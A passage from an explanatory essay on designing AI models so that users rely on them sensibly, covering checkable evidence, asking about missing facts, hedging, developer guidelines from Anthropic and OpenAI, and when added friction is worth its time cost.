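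Second, an assistant should show evidence that the user can check faster than she could find the answer herself. For a population figure, it could quote the sentence that contains the figure and name the census office beside it, since a link to a long report would save her little time. Most people in the source experiment never clicked, so evidence is more likely to be read if it is already on the screen.

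Third, it should point out when the user has relevant information it lacks. A chatbot can give the usual dose of a medicine, but it can't account for a patient's kidney disease unless she mentions it. It can ask about her health or list the facts that would change its answer. The health chatbots that interviewed people about their symptoms gave more accurate lists of diagnoses than the one that let users lead the conversation, so asking can also improve the answer. But none of the trials above tested whether such prompts help people decide when to overrule a model. An assistant may also treat a user's opinion as fact, so it is better for it to ask about her symptoms than for her diagnosis.

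### What developers say they want

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which includes not conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic considers it healthy for people to depend on Claude for some things if they would endorse doing so on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

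The constitution compares trusting an AI with trusting a good doctor or an encyclopedia. Such trust can be appropriate even when people can't check what they are told, provided that the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to its reliability. The second condition is close to the sensitivity test that critics of reliance apply. A model can't meet this condition by accuracy alone, because people also need outside tests, visible corrections or some other way to find out if it gets worse.

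The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order fits the medical trial, in which hedging did a little harm when the answer was right and more good when it was wrong. How often a model should hedge also depends on how much better or worse one outcome is than another, and those differences are much larger for a drug dose than for a quiz question.

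OpenAI also discourages vague or habitual disclaimers, and prefers ordinary words to percentages unless the user asks for a number or an expert would naturally give one. The evidence mostly supports its position on disclaimers, although one result on law school questions favoured them. The evidence on words and numbers is less clear. People misread percentages, but the weaker effect of "It's unclear" compared with "I'm not sure" suggests that small changes of wording also matter. A number has the advantage that someone can later compare it with how often the model was right.

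These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. They aren't evidence that the models behave that way, or that users rely on the models more sensibly as a result.

### Does friction waste time when the model is nearly always right?

One objection is that these measures slow people down for little benefit when a chatbot is reliable. This is largely correct for measures that apply to every answer. Suppose hedging every answer had the same effect as the first-person hedges in the medical trial, so that people rejected 8 percent more of the wrong answers and 3 percent more of the right ones. With a model that is right 99 percent of the time, they would reject about 30 more right answers in every 1,000 answers, and fewer than one more wrong answer. They would also spend time on the extra checking.

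Checking sources can take a lot of time for each additional right answer. In the source experiment, people who opened a source spent about a minute longer on the question and were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Even if opening a source caused the whole difference, each additional right answer took more than nine extra minutes. That would be too long for a pub quiz but well worth it for a contract, where a mistake could be serious.

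Adding friction only where errors are likely or serious answers the objection. Take the chatbot that marks 20 of its 100 answers as doubtful, including eight of its ten errors. If looking up an answer takes two minutes and a wrong one causes ten minutes of trouble, as in the atlas example, looking up all 100 answers takes 200 minutes and saves only 100. Looking up only the 20 doubtful ones takes 40 minutes and saves 80. The two unmarked errors cause 20 minutes of trouble, but finding them would take another 160.

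Friction can also be worthwhile even when the model is very accurate, if an error could be as harmful as giving a child the wrong dose of medicine. For a student, the effort may be the purpose of the exercise, so a tutor that withholds the final answer can be useful even if it makes her slower and no more accurate that day.
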